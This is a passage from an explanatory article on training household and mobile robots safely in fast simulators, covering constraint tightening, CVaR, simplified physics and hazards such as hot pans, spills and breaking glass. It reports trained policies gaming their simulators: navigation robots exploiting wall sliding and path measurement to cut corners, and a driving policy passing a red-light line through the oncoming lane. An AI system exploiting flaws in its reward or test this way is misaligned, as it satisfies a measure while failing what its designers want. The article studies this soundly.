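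*Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) solves the second problem by starting the copies at different points in the episode. Before training, the first group of copies runs for zero steps, the next for ten, the next for twenty, and so on. With episodes of 1,000 steps, 100 groups cover the whole episode, so every batch includes some robots at the stove.

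They tested staggered starts on a simple chain of levels, each with one correct action. Ordinary training got worse as episodes got longer, which they attribute to the algorithm forgetting the early levels before it returned to them. With staggered starts, performance stayed high.

Lim and Yoo use the staggered copies to estimate the cost of an episode without waiting for one to finish. They average the cost within each group and then add up the averages:

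$$\hat{C} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{E_m} \sum_{e \in \text{group } m} \left(\text{cost of copy } e \text{ over its ten steps}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of groups and $E_m$ the number of copies in group $m$. If the average is 0.27 in each of 100 groups, the estimated cost of an episode is 27. Every action in this estimate comes from the current policy.

The states at the start of each segment still come from earlier policies. A careless earlier version of the robot may have left the towel beside the burner, and training then attributes the fire to the current version. Lim and Yoo train a small network to correct for this, but the correction had little effect in their tests. Their tasks contain only a goal, eight danger zones and one fragile vase, so an earlier policy can leave little behind. They say tasks with a greater mismatch would be a better test.

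A batch can also look safe by luck. To allow for this, Lim and Yoo require the estimated cost plus a safety margin to stay below the limit, which they call constraint tightening. Most of the margin is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{E}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)},$$

where $E$ is the number of copies, $S^2$ the variance of their individual cost estimates, $R$ the largest estimate one copy could give, and $\delta$ the accepted risk of error, here 5%.

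The margin can be large. Suppose, as a simplification, that each robot spends either all ten of its steps in a danger zone or none. A robot in a danger zone then counts as an episode cost of 1,000, which makes $R = 1{,}000$ and the variance large. The estimate plus the margin stays below 25 only if the estimate is at most about 13.6 with 2,000 copies, or about 19.7 with 8,000.

Lim and Yoo measured costs close to these values. In their Point/Goal task, a simple robot drives to a series of goals, and the cost limit is 25. The learning algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), restricts the predicted cost of each update, so it depends on an accurate cost estimate as much as a Lagrangian method does.

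| Resets | Tightening | Copies | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 2,000 | 15.1 | 55.5 |
| Staggered | No | 2,000 | 14.6 | 27.1 |
| Staggered | Yes | 2,000 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Staggered | No | 8,000 | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| Staggered | Yes | 8,000 | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| Staggered | Yes | 32,000 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

Staggered resets and the new cost estimate removed most of the excess cost with almost no loss of reward. Tightening the constraint then brought the cost below the limit but halved the reward at 2,000 copies. With more copies, the margin shrank and the robot could use more of the cost it was allowed. Higher throughput therefore directly reduces the over-caution that a small batch causes.

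Part of the higher reward probably comes from more experience, because every run had 500 updates and the 8,000 copies produced four times as many steps in total. Lim and Yoo also compared two ways to collect 80,000 steps per update. With tightening, 8,000 copies running ten steps each reached a reward of 18.8, while 2,000 copies running forty steps each reached 16.4 and took longer.

Training on short segments generally earned less reward than ordinary training on complete episodes for the same number of steps. It was much faster in real time, though, and with 8,000 copies it reached a similar reward and kept closer to the cost limit. Learning less per step is practical only when the simulator runs steps quickly. The run with 8,000 copies used 40 million steps, which would take 19 days at the 24 SPS of OmniGibson's smaller home.

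### One fire in a million steps

The danger zones in these tasks are so common that a robot that ignores them enters one many times in each episode. Suppose instead that a fire starts once in every million steps. The chance that an update of 20,000 steps contains no fire is

$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx e^{-0.02} \approx 98\%.$$

In a run of 500 updates, the robot would meet about ten fires.

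If a fire costs 10,000 units and an episode has 1,000 steps, the average cost is 10 per episode. To halve the number of fires, a designer could set a limit of 5. The Lagrangian weight stays at zero until the first fire. When a fire occurs, the measured cost jumps to 500 per episode, because each update covers 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes. With $\eta = 3$, the weight rises by about 1.5. Each update without a fire then lowers it by 0.015, so it returns to zero after 99 such updates in a row, which has about a one in seven chance of happening. On average the weight moves in the right direction, but at any moment it depends mostly on how long ago the last fire happened.

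Even a high weight on cost has little effect in an update without a fire, because the cost it multiplies is zero. A cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current state, can carry some information from earlier fires into such an update, but it has few examples to learn from.

Constraint tightening makes matters worse here. The second part of the margin depends on the largest cost one copy could imply, even if no copy has a fire. With 2,000 copies and a fire that counts once, this part would be about 4,300, while the limit is 5. No policy could satisfy the constraint, so the algorithm would keep updating the policy to reduce cost, no matter how much reward the robot lost. Bringing this part of the margin down to 5 would take about 1.7 million copies.

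Larger batches are a more practical use of throughput. The batch for each update needs about 3 million steps to have a 95% chance of containing at least one fire. Collecting those steps takes three seconds at 1 million SPS and 35 hours at 24 SPS.

Storing old experience also helps. Tomilin and colleagues tested a Lagrangian method that keeps the latest million steps and uses each about 16 times. If a fire occurs on average once per million steps, the store would contain at least one fire about 63% of the time. In a speed test on one task, the same kind of training without a cost limit ran at a third of the speed of ordinary PPO, but still reached about 200,000 SPS.

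### Limiting the worst episodes

A robot can meet a limit on average cost and still be more dangerous than one that exceeds it. Suppose one robot brushes against a warm pan on 30 steps of every episode, at a cost of 1 each time. Its average cost per episode is 30, so it fails a limit of 25. A second robot never touches the pan but starts a fire, at a cost of 10,000, in one episode out of 1,000. Its average cost per episode is 10, so it passes.

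*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also describes a cap on how often an episode's total cost may exceed a threshold. This cap doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores how far the cost exceeds the threshold. If 99% of episodes have to stay below a total cost of 25, the robot that starts fires still passes, because 99.9% of its episodes have zero cost.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. If $C$ is the cost of an episode,

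$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{z}\left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - z,\, 0)\right]\right\},$$

where the best $z$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. For the robot that starts fires, the worst 1% of 1,000 episodes are one fire and nine episodes without any cost, so the CVaR is 1,000, far above the limit. For the robot that brushes the pan it is 30.

The designer still has to choose $\alpha$ to suit the hazard. When costs are never negative, CVaR can't exceed the average cost divided by $\alpha$, so at 1% it is at most 100 times the average. If the fire happened in one episode out of 100,000, the CVaR at 1% would be only 10, and the robot would pass again. CVaR would reflect the fire's full cost of 10,000 only if $\alpha$ were one in 100,000 or less.

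A smaller $\alpha$ needs more data because the estimate uses only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Basing the estimate on 100 episodes requires running 10,000 episodes at $\alpha = 1\%$ and 10 million at $\alpha = 0.001\%$. At 1,000 steps per episode, even the 10,000 episodes take 10 million steps, as many as the entire training run with 2,000 copies.

The fastest training setups also discard information needed to calculate CVaR. An average cost of 25 could mean that every episode costs 25, or that one in forty costs 1,000 and the rest nothing. Adding up averages from ten-step segments gives the same total in both cases, so it can't show how bad the worst episodes are. To estimate CVaR, an algorithm would have to follow each copy through a complete episode, which spans 100 policies, or train a critic to predict the full distribution of episode costs. Lim and Yoo suggest such critics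 to estimate average cost more accurately. Neither they nor Tomilin and colleagues tested a limit on CVaR, so how well such a limit works at these speeds is still unknown.

Importance sampling can produce the worst episodes with less simulation, but to use them for CVaR, the algorithm still has to keep each episode's cost and weight together until the episode ends.

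## What navigation and driving experiments show about simplified physics

In one navigation experiment, policies trained with almost no physics avoided obstacles on a real robot better than those trained with detailed physics. The simple simulator was much faster, and it may also have modeled the robot's motion more accurately. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, however, simulated robots learned to scrape along walls to save time because one simplified collision rule was unrealistic. Later work on self-driving cars and a running four-legged robot suggests that simple physics is good enough for learning to avoid collisions, provided the simulator handles the collision itself correctly.

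### A walking robot without legs

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) tested the common assumption that policies trained with more realistic physics work better on real robots. The robot had to walk to a given point in an unfamiliar building without a map, using a depth camera and an estimate of its own movement. Once a second, the policy chose the body's forward, sideways and turning speeds. A separate low-level controller worked out how to move the legs.

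In kinematic training, the simulator left out the legs and moved the body directly to where it would be after a second at the chosen speed. If the robot would have hit something there, it stayed where it was. In dynamic training, a controller commanded the joints 240 times a second, and the physics engine Bullet computed the forces and contacts.

The team trained both kinds of policy in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, for three four-legged robots: the A1 and AlienGo from Unitree, and the larger Spot from Boston Dynamics. Each policy trained for three days on eight GPUs, and each combination was repeated with three random seeds. In tests on 1,100 simulated episodes, the kinematic policies did best overall. They usually did better even when the test simulated the legs, which they had never used in training. With simulated legs, A1 policies trained in iGibson succeeded in 62.1% of episodes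 if their training was kinematic and 24.2% if it was dynamic.

The team then tested the policies on a real Spot in an office lobby with couches, tables and bookshelves. They ran three seeds on five routes, for 15 trials per condition. To protect the robot, they left Spot's own collision avoidance on, set to act at 10 centimetres from an obstacle. They recorded a near-collision whenever the robot came within 20 centimetres of one.

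| Training | Success on the real Spot | Actions per trial | Near-collisions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, kinematic | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| iGibson, kinematic | 100% | 33.1 | 4.5 |
| Habitat, dynamic | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, dynamic | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |

Among policies trained in Habitat, the dynamic ones had thirteen times as many near-collisions as the kinematic ones. This was partly because their trials lasted four times as long, and a robot stuck beside a couch keeps adding to the count. Per action, the dynamic policies had about three times as many near-collisions.

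### Why the simpler simulator did better

Truong and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that faster simulation gives a policy more experience. In a longer comparison with the A1 in Habitat, kinematic training ran for three days and covered about 500 million steps, while dynamic training ran for seven days and covered about 50 million. These runs averaged about 1,900 and 83 steps per second. The kinematic policies' success rate was 12 percentage points higher, even in tests with simulated legs.

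The second cause is overfitting, or learning behavior that works only with one simulator's physics. A1 policies trained dynamically in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of episodes with Habitat's leg physics but only 22.3% with iGibson's, although both simulators use Bullet. The gap generally widened with training, and for the A1 it grew from 7.8 percentage points after 12 million steps to 27.2 after 50 million. The widening is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because a policy that rarely succeeds can't have a large gap, so some widening is likely as any policy improves.

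The experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes, because the kinematic policies had more experience and also no leg physics to overfit to. A cleaner test on the real Spot would include a kinematic policy stopped at 50 million steps, or a dynamic one trained for 500 million, which would have taken about 70 days. Truong and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare policies by training time because researchers are limited by time rather than steps, which is reasonable for someone choosing between these two simulators. But a faster dynamic simulator would fix only the lack of experience, not any overfitting to leg physics, so it matters how much of the difference came from each.

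Two details suggest that experience was not the whole explanation. Habitat runs about twelve times as fast as iGibson, so the dynamic policies from iGibson probably had the least experience, yet they did better on the real robot than the dynamic policies from Habitat. With 15 trials each, the difference in success could be chance. Truong and colleagues also say they trained the A1 policies to convergence. If so, more of the same training might not have helped the dynamic ones much.

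Kinematic simulation may also have been more accurate than dynamic simulation for Spot. Boston Dynamics doesn't publish Spot's controller, so the dynamic simulation used a substitute, which followed speed commands poorly on robots other than the A1. Fast walking could be unstable in this simulation but not on the real robot. The detailed but inaccurate physics made the dynamic policies overcautious, and they learned to command low speeds. Kinematic simulation assumes that the robot moves as commanded, which was nearly true of the real Spot. Its forward speed typically differed from the command by only about 0.05 metres per second, for commands of up to 0.5 metres per second.

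The team also used these measurements to make the kinematic simulation more realistic by adding random errors of the same size to each movement, which required only a few random numbers per step. Policies trained this way still succeeded in every real trial, took more direct routes, and had 2.5 to 2.8 near-collisions per trial instead of 3.1.

### How far the result extends

A policy that succeeds in all 15 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. The trials also all used the same five routes. The experiment is good evidence that kinematic training worked better than this dynamic training, but it can't show how the policies would handle a hazard that occurs once in a thousand trips.

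The result also depends on a reliable low-level controller. A kinematic simulator moves the robot directly from place to place, so the robot can't fall over and the policy learns nothing about falling. On the real Spot, Boston Dynamics' controller kept the robot upright. Truong and colleagues say that kinematic simulation isn't suitable for learning to walk or for skilled work with the hands, where the policy has to learn about contact.

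The speed difference has since become less important. Bullet ran on CPUs, and each of the policy's steps covered one second, so dynamic training simulated about 83 seconds per real second and kinematic training about 1,900. On a GPU, Isaac Gym simulated about 9,000 seconds per real second for four-legged robots on flat ground, though without cameras. Still, developers can now get hundreds of millions of steps without giving up leg physics, although overfitting remains a problem at any speed.

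### When hitting a wall saves time

The robots in that experiment stopped when they hit something. By default, Habitat instead slid a robot along a wall when it moved forward into one, as many video games do to make characters easier to steer. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that robots had learned to exploit this sliding.

Suppose that the simulator keeps the part of the movement that runs parallel to the wall. A robot that tries to move a distance $d$ at an angle $\theta$ to the wall then still advances by

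$$d\cos\theta.$$

A simulated robot that takes a 25-centimetre step into the wall at an angle of 30 degrees still moves almost 22 centimetres. It loses only 13% of its progress, whereas a real robot with a bump sensor would stop.

The way Habitat measured distance made collisions even more attractive. Researchers commonly score navigation by success weighted by path length (SPL),

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\,\ell_i)},$$

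where $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if the robot reached the goal in episode $i$ and 0 if not, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the length of the route it took. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from the robot's old position to its new one, even if that line went through a wall. A robot that slid around a corner therefore got credit for a shorter route than it could really have taken. After 500 million steps of training, robots had learned to cut corners in this way. More training would not have corrected the habit, because within the simulator it was the right thing to do.

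To find out how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues tested nine policies on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a room with cardboard obstacles. They also scanned the room in 3D and repeated the same routes in the simulated copy. The real tests took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones less than a minute. The team then calculated the correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulator predicted the differences between policies perfectly, and 0 that it didn't predict them at all.

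| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

When the simulator let the robot slide along obstacles it hit, almost all the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The simulated rates were therefore almost no help in choosing the most reliable policy. Making the simulated robot stop when it hit something fixed this and required no extra physics.

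Kadian and colleagues also tried adding random errors to the simulated movements, since no real robot moves exactly as commanded. The simulator predicted the real results best without these errors. They suspect that the error model, which came from other researchers' earlier measurements, didn't match conditions in their room. The errors that helped Spot came from measurements of Spot itself. Accurate obstacle shapes mattered more in Kadian's test. When the team deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned room, the correlation fell by 23%.

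The improved correlations are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the best of 22 simulator settings using the same nine policies. They also changed only the simulator used for testing, not the trained policies. The results therefore show that tests without sliding predict real performance better, but not how much training without sliding helps. Among the policies that used colour images, the one trained with sliding had the highest real SPL, at 0.61 compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for the other two. Those two had also trained with random movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

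Tests in simulated homes give clearer evidence that policies trained with sliding learn to rely on it. When the team turned sliding off, the success weighted by path length (SPL) of a depth-camera policy trained with sliding fell from 0.66 to 0.35. The SPL of two similar policies trained without sliding fell from 0.68 to 0.59 and from 0.78 to 0.53.

Habitat left sliding on by default. According to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), researchers now commonly turn it off, but one published method, FGPrompt, still used it for both training and testing. Such a setting is easy to miss because its value can depend on several configuration files.

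### Learning to drive without tyres

The largest test of simplified physics comes from self-driving research. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. Gigaflow ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and simulated about 1.2 million steps per second, including the time spent on learning.

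Gigaflow saves time by not producing camera images. The policy receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, along with points that mark the lanes and road edges. The physics is simple too. According to *SHRED* (2026), which presents a later driving simulator, all of Gigaflow's road users, including pedestrians, move by the same bicycle model. The standard version of this model treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel a distance $L$ apart:

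$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the car's position, $v$ is its speed, $\theta$ its direction and $\delta$ the steering angle. A dot means the rate of change. In Gigaflow, the policy controls jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. Moving a car takes only a few calculations per step, and the model contains no tyres or suspension.

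Training uses self-play, in which the same policy controls every road user. Each road user gets its own random reward weights, which the others can't see, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. The policy therefore meets dangerous drivers without anyone scripting them. The algorithm also discards up to 80% of the samples, mainly those in which events went as predicted, such as driving straight along a quiet road.

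In a long simulated test, the finished policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (collisions or cars leaving the road). High throughput makes it possible to measure hazards this rare, because at its training speed Gigaflow simulates 17.5 years of driving in 25 minutes. But the average applies only to simulated traffic, where the same policy drives all the cars.

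Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy in three outside benchmarks, where it beat the previous best results without training on any of them. The policy had 187 collisions in one benchmark of 44,097 short scenarios based on recorded traffic. The team assessed these collisions itself and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a benchmark-controlled car drove into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

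High throughput doesn't guarantee such results. The policies in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) crashed about once every 30 minutes. The simulators and tests were too different to compare the results directly.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, using a different fast simulator. In early experiments, their cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because nothing in the simulator limited the tyres' grip. On a real road, a car at speed $v$ in a bend of radius $R$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$, and the tyres can provide at most $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The highest possible speed is therefore

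$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}.$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, a car can take a bend with a radius of 20 metres at up to about 42 km/h. The training simulator included a friction limit that made cars run wide if they entered a bend too fast. It also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration. Without this variation in response, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complex vehicle physics.

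The better of their two policies trained on 57 years of driving, far less than Gigaflow's, but collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely in the CARLA tests. It scored only 29 overall on one of these tests, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, and many of its violations were at red lights and stop signs. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane and penalised cars for crossing it, so the policy sometimes went around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Like the robots that slid along walls, the policy exploited a simulator rule that didn't fully capture the behaviour its designers wanted. Sisask and colleagues conclude that collisions and departures from the road are still too frequent for real traffic.

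A policy for a real car would also have to cope with imperfect sensors. *Pictura* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's policy relies on information about its surroundings that few if any on-board sensors can provide. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) proposes training on simple rendered images instead. It argues that the images don't need to look realistic if they contain the information needed for planning.

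### Running fast among obstacles

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested fast training on a real robot, a small four-legged Unitree Go1 that learned to run to a goal without hitting anything. The policy commands the joints directly, so the simulation had to include the legs, which Truong's team had left out. The main policy trained for about 614 million steps in roughly four hours on one consumer GPU, with 1,280 simulated copies of the robot running in Isaac Gym.

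The team simplified the obstacles and the robot's vision instead. Every obstacle in training was a cylinder with a radius of 40 centimetres, and the robot sensed only 11 distances, spread over the 90 degrees in front of it. A short formula gives the distance to a cylinder, so the simulator didn't have to render images. For the real robot, the team used objects of many shapes to train a separate network that estimates the 11 distances from a depth camera.

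The main policy loses 100 points for a collision, but in difficult simulated tests it still collided in 21.7% of episodes. He and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict whether it was about to fail. The network learns a value $V$ that approximately satisfies

$$V(s) = \max\left\{\zeta(s),\ \min\left\{\ell(s),\ V(s')\right\}\right\},$$

where $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next one under the main policy. The function $\zeta$ is positive during a collision, and $\ell$ is zero or negative at the goal. If $V$ is zero or negative, the robot should reach the goal without a collision. When the predicted value rises above a threshold just below zero, a recovery policy takes over and steers the robot at a speed and in a direction that the network considers safe.

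The network learned from 200,000 simulated episodes. The team also labelled the steps just before each collision as increasingly dangerous, so one accident provided ten graded examples. Without these labels, the complete system collided in 14.7% of test episodes instead of 5.7%. The same technique could help with rarer hazards, where each example is more valuable.

The team compared the system with the main policy alone and with a Lagrangian method.

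| Method, in simulation | Success | Collision | Out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Lagrangian method | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Main policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |

Both safer methods ran out of time more often, but the recovery system lost much less speed than the Lagrangian method. Halving the reward for speed made the Lagrangian policy so cautious that it ran out of time in 43.5% of episodes.

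On the real robot, the complete system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 trials at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a hall with furniture and an outdoor playground. The robot's top speed was 3.1 metres per second. Its one collision in the corridor happened because the vision network failed to detect an object in the dim light, so better contact physics would not have prevented it.

The contact physics was also inexact. During training, the team varied the friction and the robot's mass and applied random forces to the joints, so that the policy could not rely on exact values. Without the random forces, the real robot hit its head on the ground while running. This variation partly addresses the overfitting that Truong and colleagues found. The team didn't simulate moving obstacles. The robot still dodged people and a stroller in demonstrations, but He and colleagues warn that it may not avoid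 objects that move faster than the robot can under its recovery policy.

### The hazard that the simplifications left intact

Truong et al. left out legs, Gigaflow left out tyres, and He et al. replaced furniture with cylinders. All three simulators still represented collisions, the hazard each policy had to avoid. Whether two objects collide depends on their positions and shapes, which even a kinematic simulator tracks. So the simplifications added little simulator error for this hazard, and the extra steps they allowed could reduce sampling error.

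To teach a robot to avoid collisions, a simulator has to detect them and make them worse for the robot than avoiding them, but it doesn't have to reproduce their consequences in detail. Habitat detected collisions when it slid robots along walls, but the robots lost almost nothing by colliding. In Truong's training, each collision subtracted 0.03 points and reaching the goal added 10, so much of the incentive to avoid obstacles probably came from the rule that a robot stayed where it was if its next move would hit something. A real robot might bounce off the obstacle or knock it over, but staying in place was realistic enough for learning to walk around it.

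A simulator can meet this condition for one hazard and fail it for another. The kinematic Spot could not fall, and the cars in Tartu could not skid until the team added a friction limit. In the same kind of simulator, a robot that clears tables could learn to avoid driving into a resident's chair, but with magical grasp it could not learn how a wet glass slips.

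## Which household hazards need which physics

A robot clearing a table beside a stove has to deal with heat, water and cloth as well as collisions. To train it, a simulator needs only one temperature value for a hot pan and a slippery patch of floor for most spills. Gripping a wet glass requires simulated contact forces, and carrying a towel past a lit burner requires simulated cloth. Published household safety tests mostly use simple rules instead of computationally intensive physics, and the models tested fail mainly because they don't identify the danger. But these tests include few accidents caused by clumsy handling, so they can't show that such physics is unnecessary.

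| Hazard | Least physics needed | Cheaper rule | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow knocks over a glass | Rigid contact with friction | Every touch counts as an accident | Penalises harmless nudges |
| Glass slips or cracks in the gripper | Contact force and friction | None that teaches grip strength | – |
| Robot touches a hot pan | One temperature per pan | The pan is hot while the burner is on | Misses a pan that is still cooling |
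| Robot or resident slips on a spill | A patch of floor with low friction | A "wet floor" flag | Misses water that runs, drips or soaks in |
| Towel catches fire | Cloth shape and an ignition temperature | A minimum distance from lit burners | Forbids safe handling nearby |

### The glass

A robot can learn to keep its elbow away from glasses in a kinematic simulator, provided the simulated arm has the same shape as the real one. The designer can count every touch as an accident, but then the robot also learns to avoid harmless nudges.

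To tell a nudge from an accident, the simulator needs rigid contact and friction. Suppose the arm slowly pushes a glass with a base of radius $r$ at a height $h$ above the counter, and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$. The glass tips over instead of sliding if

$$h > \frac{r}{\mu}.$$

If a glass has a radius of 3 centimetres and a friction coefficient of 0.4 with the counter, a push tips it when it lands more than 7.5 centimetres up. The weight of the glass cancels out, so the simulator needs the right shape and friction but not the right mass. On a wet counter with a coefficient of 0.2, the push must land more than 15 centimetres up to tip the glass. Many glasses are shorter than that and would slide, perhaps over the edge.

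Holding the glass depends on force. Two fingers that each press with force $N$ can hold a glass of mass $m$ only if

$$N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

To hold a half-kilogram glass of water, each finger has to press with about 5 newtons if the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.5, and with about 12 newtons if the glass is wet and $\mu$ is 0.2. Pressing too hard can crack the glass. With magical grasp, the glass can't slip or crack in the robot's grip, so the robot can't learn how hard to squeeze.

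### How far to trust a simulated force

OmniGibson breaks a glass when the contact force exceeds a set limit. That works only if the simulated force resembles the real one, and a simulator can get the motion right and the force badly wrong. If a glass of mass $m$ hits the floor at speed $v$ and bounces up at speed $ev$, the average force during the impact is

$$F = \frac{m v (1 + e)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is how long the impact lasts. A 0.3-kilogram glass that falls 90 centimetres lands at about 4.2 metres per second. If it stops dead in one millisecond, the average force is about 1,260 newtons. A simulator that stops it within one step of 1/60 of a second computes about 76 newtons, and one with steps of 1/100 of a second computes about 126. The glass ends up lying on the floor in all three cases.

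A breaking limit in newtons therefore has to be set for both the glass and the simulator's step length. A developer could instead limit the change in momentum, $mv(1+e)$, which doesn't depend on $\tau$. But a carpet can change the glass's momentum by the same amount as a tile with much less force, so each kind of floor would need its own limit.

Measurements of real impacts support simulated motion more than simulated force. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) fitted the contact settings of three physics engines, Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, to recorded experiments. For a cube tossed onto a table, the engines reproduced impacts without a bounce surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce bounces. For a two-legged robot landing from a jump, they captured the overall motion, though differences between the real robot and its simulated model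 limited the accuracy. Because the comparison covers trajectories rather than peak forces, it gives some confidence in predictions of where a falling glass will end up, but much less in predictions of whether it will break.

Developers also can't rely on one engine for every kind of contact. *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022) surveys earlier comparisons and reports that PyBullet and Drake did better than MuJoCo on impacts. In another comparison, of assembly tasks, PhysX did better with simple objects and Bullet with complex ones.

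### Real finger contact at three times the speed

Training with simulated finger contact can be at least as fast as training with magical grasp. *ManiSkill-HAB* rebuilt Habitat 2.0's household tasks in ManiSkill3 and required the robot to grasp objects with its fingers. In a speed test on one RTX 4090 GPU, it reached 4,299 SPS with 4,096 copies. Habitat peaked at 1,398 SPS and used more GPU memory.

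The robot in this test replayed a recorded movement and bumped into five objects, so the test measured contact but not gripping. Habitat also ran faster per copy. The speedup came from running physics on the GPU and from a more efficient renderer. A GPU version with magical grasp might be faster still. The developers increased both speed and contact fidelity by reorganising the computation, but they can do this only once.

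Fingers also make the tasks harder to learn. The developers trained a separate policy for each object, with 50 million steps for each picking policy. These policies picked up their objects in 67% to 88% of test episodes, depending on the task. In the test apartments, the robot never closed the fridge because the open door stood against a wall and the arm couldn't reach the handle, a failure that doesn't show up with magical grasp.

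The simulator doesn't model breaking. A program uses the simulator's records to label events in each episode, such as when the robot touched, grasped or dropped the object. It also adds up the robot's collision forces over the episode and marks it as a failure if they total more than 5,000 newtons, an average of 25 newtons per step in a full 200-step episode. This limit rules out rough handling in general but may miss a single blow that breaks something. A robot that hits a glass once with 1,000 newtons could pass, while one that leans on the furniture with 30 newtons throughout would fail.

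The developers then used the labels to choose demonstrations for imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour. One policy learned from episodes in which the robot placed groceries at the target, and another from episodes in which it dropped them from further away. In the training apartments, the first policy placed objects 3.17 times for every drop, and the second dropped them 2.22 times for every placement. Their success rates were similar, at 46% and 49%. Choosing demonstrations by a simple label made the robot gentler without the need to simulate breakage, although the first policy still dropped things fairly often.

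### The pan

A hot pan needs the least physics. The simulator only has to store one temperature and check whether the gripper touches the pan, which takes far less computing time than simulating fluids or cloth.

Some benchmarks use even less. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, tested models on 66 simulated tabletop scenes. In scenes with a hot object, they compute a safety score

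$$q = d - d_{\min},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the hot region and $d_{\min}$ the smallest safe distance. A negative score is a violation, and a small positive score adds to a running total of risk.

A distance rule works if the designer knows which regions are hot. Tying the heat to the burner switch would be a mistake, because pans cool slowly. Suppose a pan at 200 °C cools towards a room temperature of 20 °C with HomeLoop's time constant of 250 seconds. It reaches 50 °C after

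$$250 \ln\frac{200 - 20}{50 - 20} \approx 450\ \text{seconds}.$$

A robot trained with the switch rule would treat a dangerous pan as safe for seven and a half minutes. Storing the pan's temperature fixes this. Spattering oil is harder to simulate because the program would have to track the drops.

Hazards that take little compute to simulate can still be hard to avoid. Of the five kinds of physical hazard that Lyu and colleagues tested, heat was the hardest. The best of the four models with full results completed 35% of the heat scenes safely, compared with 47% of the scenes where the danger came from doing things in the wrong order. For the worst model, the figures were 12% and 27%. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the precise spatial judgement needed to stay clear of a hot object. In one episode, a robot lifted a pot successfully but spent about 40% of the time too close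 to the heat, and simulating heat flow more realistically would not have corrected its path.

### The water

For someone who might slip, the important facts about a spill are where the floor is wet and how slippery it is. A program can estimate the wet area without simulating any flow. If a volume $V$ of water settles to a depth $b$, it covers an area of

$$A = \frac{V}{b}.$$

A quarter-litre puddle 2.5 millimetres deep covers a tenth of a square metre, a disc about 36 centimetres across. The simulator can lower the friction there and remove the disc when the robot wipes the floor. If the robot only has to avoid or report puddles, flagging that patch of floor would be enough.

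The disc is a poor substitute when the danger depends on where the water flows. On a sloping floor, the spill may run under a cabinet and into a power strip. A robot trained with discs would learn to wipe up the puddle but not to move the power strip first.

Dangerous pouring can also be detected with a rule that takes little computation. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots carry out dangerous household instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. It counts a robot as committed to that hazard once the cup enters a region above the laptop. This rule detects a robot that follows the instruction, but it misses a splash from a cup half a metre away and would also count a robot that carried a closed bottle over the laptop. *HazardArena* uses the rule to evaluate robots, not to train them, and as a training penalty it would probably make them overcautious.

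### The towel

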